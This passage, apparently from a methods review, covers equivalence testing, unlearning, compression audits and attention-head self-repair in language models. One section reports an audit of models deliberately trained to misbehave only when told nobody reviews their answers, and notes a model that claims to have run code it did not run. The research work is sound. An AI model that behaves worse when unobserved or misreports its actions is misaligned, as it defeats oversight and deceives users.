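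The learned facts still had a small lead before relearning began. The main measure subtracts each model's starting point, and the advantage survived further adjustment for the lead. In a secondary estimate, learned facts reached 90% probability 0.69 updates sooner than controls, a saving of about 18% of the time that fresh facts took. This estimate is less secure because some of the saving could come from starting closer to the threshold.

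Zhou had planned to avoid the problem by comparing the models once their behaviour was equivalent, but the models never came within the chosen margin. The margin was 0.03 on a measure of distance between output distributions, while two models with the same history but different random seeds were about 0.04 apart. An equivalence test between trained models needs a margin wider than the ordinary variation between seeds. Harsher training made the model perform similarly on learned and control facts, but only by pushing both to chance and ruining its ability to predict text.

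*Lost but not erased* trained speech models on German and then on French, after which they had almost completely forgotten German. Their accuracy on German, measured with the original German decoder, fell to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when the decoder received shuffled input. When retrained on German, they needed 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French. Because learning any earlier language might have produced this advantage, the experimenters also trained a group on English and then French. The models first trained on German relearned it in 12.8% fewer steps than this group needed, so most of the advantage came from German itself.

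Savings of this size show that earlier learning left a trace, but not that the capability remained intact. The speech models still needed about 86% as many steps as a model with no previous training in German. The method also requires a matched control with a known training history, which someone examining a finished model usually doesn't have.

### An audit that trains only part of a model

Limiting how many parameters fine-tuning can change is another way to separate eliciting a capability from teaching it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

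*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an audit for behaviours that a model tends to show only in situations an auditor may not think of. The auditor writes examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, usually for 100 steps, updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. Another language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts. To measure how much of the behaviour the limited training recovered, the auditor divides this score by the score after training all the parameters. The auditor then repeats the procedure with a model or behaviour believed to be a clean control.

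In the first test, Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, for example, and another left out obvious risks. Ten standard prompting attacks brought out the bad behaviour equally often in these models and in their well-behaved controls, so relying on this null result would have meant missing all five. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, each misbehaving model picked up its own hidden behaviour faster than its control.

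The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but the experimenters' test prompts showed no sign of this before fine-tuning. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training the full adapter. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large prompt search had not found in the model.

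These comparisons don't show whether a model is capable of something. One control behaviour for Gemma 3 27B was answering English questions in Greek, which the model could already do but had no known tendency to do. It needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn this habit, compared with 5% for expressing distress, a tendency it already had. Some behaviours may be harder to bring out because safety training has suppressed them, so slow learning doesn't necessarily mean the tendency is absent.

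The result depends on what fraction of the parameters is trained. Training too few teaches the model nothing, and training too many lets the controls learn the behaviour as well. Most of the planted behaviours stood out best at 3% to 10%, but one, leaving tasks unfinished, needed 10% to 50%. Gemma's distress took 5% in the comparison with Greek but 15% to 25% in another experiment. An auditor who tries several fractions and reports the one with the widest gap will sometimes find a difference by chance.

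Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour. A positive result with good controls is a reason to investigate further. Without a positive control, a negative result is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, and even with one it covers only the behaviours for which the auditor wrote examples.

### How many bits count as teaching

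No agreed number of bits separates the two cases. Donoway and colleagues report that small trainable adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning beyond a threshold, measured in bits per trainable parameter. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and 1 or more for teaching. They describe these figures as empirical and leave their theoretical basis open.

The thresholds can't serve as simple cutoffs for a measured EDL, because bits per parameter depend on the adapter's size. An EDL of 18 bits is 0.018 bits per parameter in an adapter with 1,000 parameters and 0.0018 in one with 10,000, even though the model had the same capability before fine-tuning. To use the thresholds, an experimenter has to vary the adapter's size and find where performance starts to drop.

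Small tasks also take few bits to teach. Specifying one of eight equally likely answers takes 3 bits, and Zhou's model learned facts it had never seen in about four updates. If 18 bits are enough to bring out a capability on a complex task, the capability may have been latent, but 18 bits could also teach a model several new facts. The best baseline is therefore a model known to lack the capability, trained on the same task with the same procedure.

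*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a target performance. In mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform well. For strong performance, pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes, while post-trained models needed less than a kilobyte. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, far more than the 900 that represented teaching in the worked example, but the two measures count different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The fall from megabytes to less than a kilobyte suggests that access to a capability is a matter of degree, so any cutoff between revealing and teaching would be partly a convention.

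## Claims that a removal left everything else intact

Papers on removing knowledge from a model usually report two null results, that the model can no longer answer questions about the removed subject and that its general ability hasn't changed. O'Brien and colleagues reported no degradation from filtering out dual-use biology, and Li and colleagues reported a fall of only 1.5 points on MMLU after unlearning with CUT. A weak test makes both null results more likely, so "no significant drop" doesn't show that the removal was harmless.

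### The equivalence test

In an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the change is large enough to matter and asks whether the data rule this out. The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Before running the evaluation, choose a margin m. Any change smaller than m is too small to matter.
2. Ask the original and the altered model the same n questions. Compute the change in accuracy, d, and its standard error, SE.
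3. Test the hypothesis that the true change is a loss of m or more. Reject it at the 5% level if (d + m)/SE is above 1.645.
4. Test the hypothesis that the true change is a gain of m or more. Reject it if (m − d)/SE is above 1.645.
5. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests reject.

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie entirely between −m and +m. If only a loss matters, step 3 is enough.

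The standard error depends on how many answers flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If p is the share of questions that flip and d is small, then

SE ≈ √(p/n)

Suppose accuracy falls by 0.5 points after unlearning, 12% of answers flip, and the margin is 2 points. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the number of questions.

| Questions | Standard error | 90% interval for the change | Ordinary test for a difference | Equivalence test |
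|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.73 points | −3.35 to +2.35 | p = 0.77 | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | 0.55 points | −1.40 to +0.40 | p = 0.36 | Equivalent |
| 40,000 | 0.17 points | −0.78 to −0.22 | p = 0.004 | Equivalent |

With 400 questions, the drop is far from statistically significant, but the true loss could easily be 3 points. With 4,000 questions, the data rule out a loss of 2 points. With 40,000, the drop is statistically significant, but the models still count as equivalent because the loss is smaller than the margin.

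The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true change is zero, is about

n = p × (2.93/m)²

The constant 2.93 is the sum of 1.645 and 1.28, the normal quantile that gives each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing to reject. For a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, this gives roughly 2,600 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions. If the true loss is 0.5 points, the test against a large gain almost always rejects, so the result depends on the test against a large loss. The constant then falls to 2.49, but the true loss is only 1.5 points from the margin, and the number of questions needed rises to about 3,300.

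### An audit of compressed models

Developers who compress a model, usually by quantization, also claim that nothing else changed. They often call the result "near-lossless" because accuracy moved by a fraction of a point. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined the evidence for such claims, beginning with 1,707 public comparisons between a model and its compressed version on the same questions.

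The median flip rate was 12%, but the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 points, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had still flipped in 128 of those. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Singh used the flip rate to compute each evaluation's minimum detectable effect:

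2.8 × √(p/n)

Miller's formula for two independent groups has the same form, but its variance depends on how often the models answer correctly. The variance in Singh's version depends only on how many answers flip, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions. Compression typically flips about 14% of answers on MMLU and 5% on GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. At those rates and a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that an equivalence test needs 2,164 questions for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA. Treating the two runs as independent samples would have raised the MMLU figure to 7,727. Singh's formula uses 2.49, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of rejecting. If the true change is zero, both tests reject only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% means using 2.93 instead, which requires about 39% more questions.

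Most of the public comparisons were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. For older models compressed by community members, 4.9% of comparisons passed the equivalence test at 2 points, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69.2% did neither. For newer models compressed by a vendor, the figures were 17.2%, 6.1% and 77.7%.

Singh then audited 16 published claims of equivalence from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None had a margin set in advance. None included answers to individual test questions either, so Singh had to estimate each flip rate from similar comparisons in the public data.

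The audit's most striking result did not hold up after a correction. Singh at first labelled a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if its evaluation had fewer questions than an equivalence test would need. No source had stated a margin, so Singh used the largest difference each source reported as its margin. Five claims fell short by this rule, and later four of 12, after Singh set aside one that used a graded score instead of right and wrong answers. But the sources had reported these differences as results and had not chosen them as tolerances, and the rule required the most questions from the sources with the smallest differences. A source reporting a change of 0.15 points would have needed about 178 times as many questions as with a margin of 2 points.

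Singh withdrew the label and applied a margin of 2 points to every claim. Only one of the 11 claims with enough information to check rested on too few questions. The paper introducing GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 questions, while Singh's formula requires 2,010 at an estimated flip rate of 13%. Singh treats this result as uncertain, because 1,838 would have been enough at a flip rate of 11.9% or below, and 345 of the 792 comparisons behind the estimate had rates that low. For an 80% chance that both tests reject, the GPTQ paper would have needed about 2,780 questions, but the other ten evaluations would still have been large enough. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that most of these evaluations were too small for a 2-point margin. They lacked a stated margin and the data someone else would need to run the test.

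The same arithmetic gives a rough interval for the loss Li and colleagues reported. If they used all 14,042 MMLU questions and CUT flipped 14% of the answers, as compression typically does, the 90% interval runs from 0.98 to 2.02 points. The loss would then be real, and the model would narrowly fail an equivalence test at 2 points. At a flip rate of 9%, it would pass. CUT's actual flip rate could be quite different, which is a good reason for unlearning papers to report flip rates.

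Passing the test supports a claim about one altered model, not about the method that produced it. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed four models with two methods, five times each, changing only the random sample of text used to calibrate the compression. MMLU accuracy varied between these runs 1.6 to 5.9 times as much as sampling error in the questions would explain. Unlearning runs also involve random choices, such as RMU's random vector, so a claim that a method is harmless needs several runs.

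### Margins taken from the data

Choosing a margin is partly a matter of judgement, and some researchers avoid it by reporting the smallest margin at which their data would pass. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this in a study of whether models can tell that someone has altered their internal activations. Over 11,216 paired trials, the models' answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. For a result slightly above chance, the smallest passing margin is

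(AUC − 0.5) + 1.645 × SE

which came to 0.0015. This is more useful than reporting a non-significant difference, because readers can compare the bound with whatever effect they would care about. The study also had a positive control, a model fine-tuned to report such alterations, which correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs in its test.

A margin computed this way always passes, however poor the data, so passing is not evidence of equivalence. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, therefore call such margins exclusion bounds, meaning that they rule out effects at least that large. They studied how the scores given to research proposals change when a newer version of the judge model replaces an older one. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data from 128 proposals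 excluded effects of 0.143 or more. In another experiment, with 33 proposals, the estimate was −0.08 but the bound was 0.427. Zhang and Yang call that result inconclusive rather than null, because an effect just below the bound could still matter.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, show the advantage of setting the margin first. They measured how often models adopt a user's answer after the user objects, and whether this depends on where the prompt asks for a concise reply. Their margin was 4.5 points. For Qwen3-4B, moving the instruction changed the rate by 0.7 points on 196 questions, which narrowly passed the equivalence test (p = 0.04). In a multiple-choice version with 36 questions, the same model's rate changed by 7.8 points. This wasn't significant (p = 0.10), but the data could exclude only effects above 15.2 points, so they called the result unresolved.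 When they repeated that experiment with the model at full precision, the rate changed by 11.1 points (p = 0.046, before correction for multiple tests), so treating the earlier result as a null would probably have been a mistake.

A threshold set partway through a study is harder to classify. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge model's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt, treats differences below 0.02 as unimportant. It set this threshold after results from the first judge were in, so it calls the threshold declared rather than preregistered. An earlier version, which used three judges from one vendor, reported a null result on factual questions. With 24 judges, only four of the estimates fell within the threshold.

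### Counting prompts instead of answers

An equivalence test can also pass because the researcher has counted related answers as independent. If each of several tasks contributes k results, and results from the same task have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

This factor is called the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports values between 2.4 and 12.4 for an experiment in which models edited the same code files 13 times. The 13 runs provide as much information as about five independent runs at 2.4, but barely more than one at 12.4, where further repetition adds almost nothing. With the task as the unit of analysis, one model's comparison could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so the experiment could neither show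 nor rule out an effect as large as 27.6 points.

In one experiment, Nadaf tried to remove a model's broad misalignment while preserving its ability to portray a bad character on request, and measured whether the edit reduced the misalignment more than the ability. Treating each probe as a separate observation gave a standardised difference of −0.23, with an interval inside an equivalence band fixed in advance. But some probes came from the same prompt, so they weren't independent. When Nadaf counted prompts instead, the difference was −0.30, the interval extended beyond the band, and the smallest detectable effect was larger than the band. The experiment therefore failed to find a difference but did not establish equivalence.

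### Damage that the benchmark doesn't cover

Even a precise equivalence result applies only to the average over the questions asked. Suppose unlearning destroys a model's knowledge of one MMLU subject with 198 questions, so that its accuracy there falls from 65% to the 25% expected from guessing. The model then answers about 79 fewer of MMLU's 14,042 questions correctly. This lowers its overall score by 0.6 points, so it would still pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. If the lost knowledge isn't in MMLU, the score doesn't change, and adding more MMLU questions can't reveal the loss.

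How an unlearning method works can suggest where to look for unintended damage. RMU scrambles a model's activations on forbidden text, and harmless text with similar vocabulary may trigger the same change. For a model that has unlearned dangerous biology, ordinary questions about vaccines or laboratory safety are therefore a more demanding test than questions about history or law. Researchers would need enough of these questions to run a separate equivalence test, since averaging them with the other questions would hide any damage.

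Some unintended losses can look like successful removal. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken models did poorly on biology questions even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. If the test had left out the passage, this lost ability to use text would have looked like forgetting.

A removal may also damage an ability that no standard benchmark measures. In another experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned a model on bad advice while preventing changes to a small set of weight directions associated with a malicious persona. This reduced broad misalignment, but it also lowered the model's score for portraying a competent bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50. Blocking changes to the same number of random directions left that score at 9.56, so the loss was specific to the persona directions. MMLU would be unlikely to detect this loss, even though a novelist using the model might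 notice it.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as a judge, the average score across 220 proposals became only 0.11 standard deviations stricter, and the interval included zero. But Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. In another comparison, a newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score but could still tell good code from bad in a code-review test, so checking only the code reviews would have missed the failure.

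The result can depend on which output is measured as well as which questions are asked. In Ferrara's study, one model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones, however many trials there were. Its stated confidence was lower when its activations had been altered, and distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647. The bound of 0.0015 applies only to the yes-or-no answers, not to the confidence ratings.

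## Removing an attention head when other parts compensate

An equivalence test can show that a model performs as well without a component as with it. The component may still have been important if another part of the model made up for its loss, but researchers often conclude that it was unimportant. Attention heads are the best-studied case of such compensation.

Each head adds its output to the residual stream, and a normalisation step rescales the stream before the model scores the possible next tokens. If we hold the rescaling fixed, the score, or logit, of the right answer is a sum with one term per component. A head's own term is its direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when we ablate the head and let later components respond. The two effects would be equal if no later component depended on the head. An ablation gives a null result when the total effect is near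 zero, which can happen even when the direct effect is large.

### Why single ablations miss both halves of a pair

In the earlier "or" circuit, where either A or B is enough, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs everything. With the full loss set to 1, the part of the loss that belongs to the pair is

loss from both − loss from A − loss from B = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

When two parts of a model can fully compensate for each other, ablating either one alone has no effect on the behaviour, even though together they account for all of it. Testing more prompts wouldn't reveal their role, because the effect of each single ablation really is zero.

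Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a wider class of tests has the same blind spot. In their example, the output is

q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the activation of a backup. While q is 1, changing b has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. A component with no connection to the output can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Nothing measured on one component at a time in the intact model can tell the two apart.

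Automated searches for the components behind a behaviour often remove parts one after another and discard any whose removal changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows how this gives an incomplete result for an "or" circuit, in which either of two inputs, A or B, is enough to produce the answer. If the search removes A first, the output stays the same, so it discards A. With A gone, removing B breaks the answer, so the search keeps only B. If it starts with B, it keeps only A. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tried three search methods on a toy transformer whose two heads form an "or" circuit. Two of the methods found one head, and the third found neither.

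Testing every combination is rarely practical. GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

### Self-repair in trained models

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. A few "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, other "backup" heads began to do the same job.

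For this circuit, Gong and colleagues report that the intact model gives the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. Late MLP layers (the layers of neurons between attention layers) normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token, and they lowered it less when the replacement had already reduced it. In the middle layers, the two responses together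 restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They measured

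self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct answer's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several families of models. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes overcorrected, making the correct answer more likely without the head.

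Partial repair makes the effect of removing a head smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If later layers restore 70% of a loss, detecting the remaining 30% takes about 11 times as many prompts as detecting the full loss at the same noise level. Rushing and Nanda think this is a modest problem for finding circuits, since a few components matter far more than the rest and would stand out anyway. They worry more about borderline components and narrow tasks where repair may be complete.

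In one of the mechanisms they identify, a later component cancels part of the head's output, which isn't redundancy. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. The table compares this case with an "or" circuit.

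| Removed | Output of the "or" circuit | Output of the head and neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.3 |
| First part (A, or the head) | 1 | 0 |
| Second part (B, or the neuron) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the second circuit, the small drop accurately measures what the model loses without the head. The direct effect is misleading there because it leaves out the subtraction that always accompanies it. In the "or" circuit, the small drop is misleading. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by removing both parts, or by removing the second part alone, which improves the output only if that part was counteracting the first.

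### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what researchers call self-repair is of this second kind. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the component, which isn't enough to distinguish a backup that switches on after a failure from a component that was responding in proportion all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the intervention.

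They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Every statement had a twin that differed in one attribute and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its twin, setting it to any value v amounts to a dose

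λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model was given. A dose of −1 sets it to its value for the opposite statement.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. To do so, they replaced that component's activation with its value on the twin statement, in a model dosed the same way, and recorded the loss. Between +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

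contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16, so the line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 at dose −1. An experimenter who neutralised the core would see this neuron "restore" 1.16 logits, but the neuron already opposed the verdict in the intact model and would now just oppose it less.

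Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions (single neurons and similar units), chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights because their contribution rose as the core's signal fell. The other 16, which they call relays, weakened along with the core. This split may not hold for directions chosen in another way. The remaining 13 were ordinary null results. Seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe the role of these 13 as unresolved rather than absent.

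The count of 68 comes from a test of the slope, which doesn't establish that the response is linear. On doses held back from the fit, the line explained 65% to 91% of the variation, but a curve fitted the same points better. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. There is therefore good evidence that the response is smooth within the normal range of activations, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear.

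The same analysis on GPT-2 small took two of the name movers as the core and tested the ten heads of the published circuit in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had labelled backups. The strongest counterweight by far was a head already known to suppress whatever name the model is about to produce. Two heads had no detectable slope. The last had a curved response, which became linear when the experimenters dosed the suppressing head as well.

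A negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. In Gong and colleagues' formula, the backup contributes 1 − q, which is also a straight line with a negative slope, but this backup is idle in the intact model and fully useful once the primary has gone. The slope shows that a component responds to the loss of the primary, while its contribution at dose +1 shows whether it was opposing the answer, idle or already helping. As a group, GPT-2's backups were already helping, with a direct contribution of 0.57 before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also don't rule out components that are unaffected by small doses and switch on only after a complete failure.

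### How much comes from renormalisation

Some self-repair involves no component taking over. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the logit when no other component responds:

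change = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If the right answer has a logit of 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27. The 2% rescaling offsets almost half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that renormalisation accounts for around 30%, whereas Ahmad and colleagues put its share at 4.5% or less. These figures measure different things. Rushing and Nanda computed the 30% as a share of the ablated head's direct effect, on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest, with each value capped between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair, which would be a different quantity. For example, if self-repair restored 70% of the direct effect, and renormalisation restored 30% of the direct effect, renormalisation would account for 43% of the self-repair. They advise treating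 the 30% as a sign that renormalisation matters, not as a precise estimate.

Ahmad and colleagues' 4.5% is a share of the change in a single later neuron's contribution. Rescaling acts on the entire logit in Rushing and Nanda's calculation, but in Ahmad and colleagues' it acts only on that neuron's much smaller contribution. Their intervention also swaps in the opposite activation, which needn't shorten the residual stream as deletion does, and the 4.5% comes from a dose far beyond a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check doesn't apply to deletion, so their result doesn't refute the earlier estimate.

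In a third measurement, this time with heads removed, Gong and colleagues held GPT-2's normalisation factors at their original values. The backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance, so renormalisation may explain about a fifth of the backup behaviour in that circuit, but not most of it.

### Zero, mean and resampled activations

An experimenter who ablates a component has to put something in its place. The usual choices are zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, which is called resampling. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin. The formula for λ gives these doses:

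| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean over equally many true and false statements | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from another statement | 3 or 1 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

In this example, zeroing the neuron overshoots. It even strengthens the neuron's signal on the false statement, since 0 is further from 3 than 1 is. Resampling leaves the signal intact about half the time and reverses it the other half. Mean ablation works best here, but its dose varies across real pairs. Ahmad and colleagues computed the doses for mean ablation of the two name movers in GPT-2. The doses averaged close to zero, but for one of the heads, 40% of pairs had doses outside the range from −1 to +1.

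Zeroing a head also tends to disturb the normalisation more than mean or resampling ablation does. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing amplified the remaining signal on every token they examined, compared with 99% of tokens for mean ablation and 91% for resampling. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer. They suggest either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation.

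The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the same 12 activations with their average, or with their values from other capital questions, had no visible effect. Each neuron had nearly the same activation on every question, typically 2.53 in size and only 0.12 from its mean, so zeroing it was a change about 21 times larger than its typical deviation.

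Both results are valid because the two experiments test different things. The neurons matter because the model needs the constant signal they supply. The resampling null is evidence that they carry nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm, at least among the questions tested. Someone who ran only one of the experiments could have wrongly concluded either that the neurons are unimportant or that they carry information specific to each city.

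The methods sometimes agree. In a second experiment, on two-step riddles, Yavuz found that zeroing and resampling the neurons selected in Qwen3-1.7B did about equal damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed whole circuits in five models and reached the same conclusions when they used the mean instead.

### Looking for the hidden partner

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become important only after others have gone. The analyst first supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then proceeds as follows:

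1. Ablate each other head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the primary set and keep it out.
3. Ablate each other head again and measure how much the output changes from there.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

In the "or" circuit, the backup scores 1 − 0 = 1 and an irrelevant component scores 0. On GPT-2's name task, the scores separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidate heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and step 3 without the subtraction reached 0.758. Removing three other heads, chosen to cause similar damage, gave an AUC of 0.40, so the method wasn't just detecting heads that become important after any disturbance.

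To check that the heads they found did the repairing, Gong and colleagues removed the primary set and held the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. Evidence beyond this well-known circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests on several kinds of heads, the scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.12.

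The method needs two runs per candidate head plus two shared runs, and no gradients. This took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The main limitation is that the analyst must already know what to remove. Single ablations can't identify the primary set if the redundancy is perfect, although a large direct effect could point to a candidate. The method also scores backups higher than neurons that merely cancel a head's output. In the earlier example, ablating the subtracting neuron changes the output by 0.7 while the head is present and by nothing once the head is gone, so the neuron's score is negative.

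Yavuz's approach needs no primary set because it tests every subset of a small group of neurons, which for 12 neurons means 4,096 subsets. In the riddle experiment, the models answered questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question about who the main character is, and the answer often changed from Scar to Simba. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the activations of four of the 12 neurons was enough to change the answer.

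Often, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Among the riddles where the full group changed the answer, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

Each extra neuron doubles the number of tests, so 20 neurons would need about a million. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their individual effects and by a gradient-based estimate of those effects, and both are zero for each neuron in a perfect "or" pair. Such a pair would probably not have been selected, and Yavuz acknowledges that the selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination.

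### What a null under joint ablation supports

If removing heads A and B together changes nothing, they aren't each other's only backup. This is stronger evidence that neither matters than two separate null results, but a third component might compensate for both. Two real effects can also cancel out. If one head adds 1 to the answer's logit and another independently subtracts 1, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. Experiments therefore need single ablations as well as joint ones.

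Removing more components makes hidden redundancy easier to detect, but it also causes more general damage. Li and Subramani found that removing the circuits for six tasks usually did more harm than removing random sets of the same size and composition. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, however, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. A drop after a joint ablation may therefore show that the model needs the removed components for almost everything, not that they were compensating for one another on the task being tested.

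*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a null result from a larger-scale search for backups. The experimenters identified a circuit that reproduced at least 85% of a model's behaviour on a task about whether things are animate. They then deleted the circuit's connections and searched the rest of the model for a replacement. In all four models, the connections they found reproduced almost none of the behaviour. This is evidence against a second compact circuit that the same method could find. The paper notes that a model might still have a backup spread over many more connections, or one that appears only with different data or a different search objective. Running the same search on GPT-2's name task, where the backups are known, would show whether the method can find backups.

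## Deleting a probe's direction without deleting the information

Researchers also ablate residual stream directions that needn't belong to any one head or neuron. They train a probe to read a variable, such as whether a statement is true, then delete the probe's direction and run the model. If its accuracy barely changes, they often conclude that the model represents the variable but doesn't use it.

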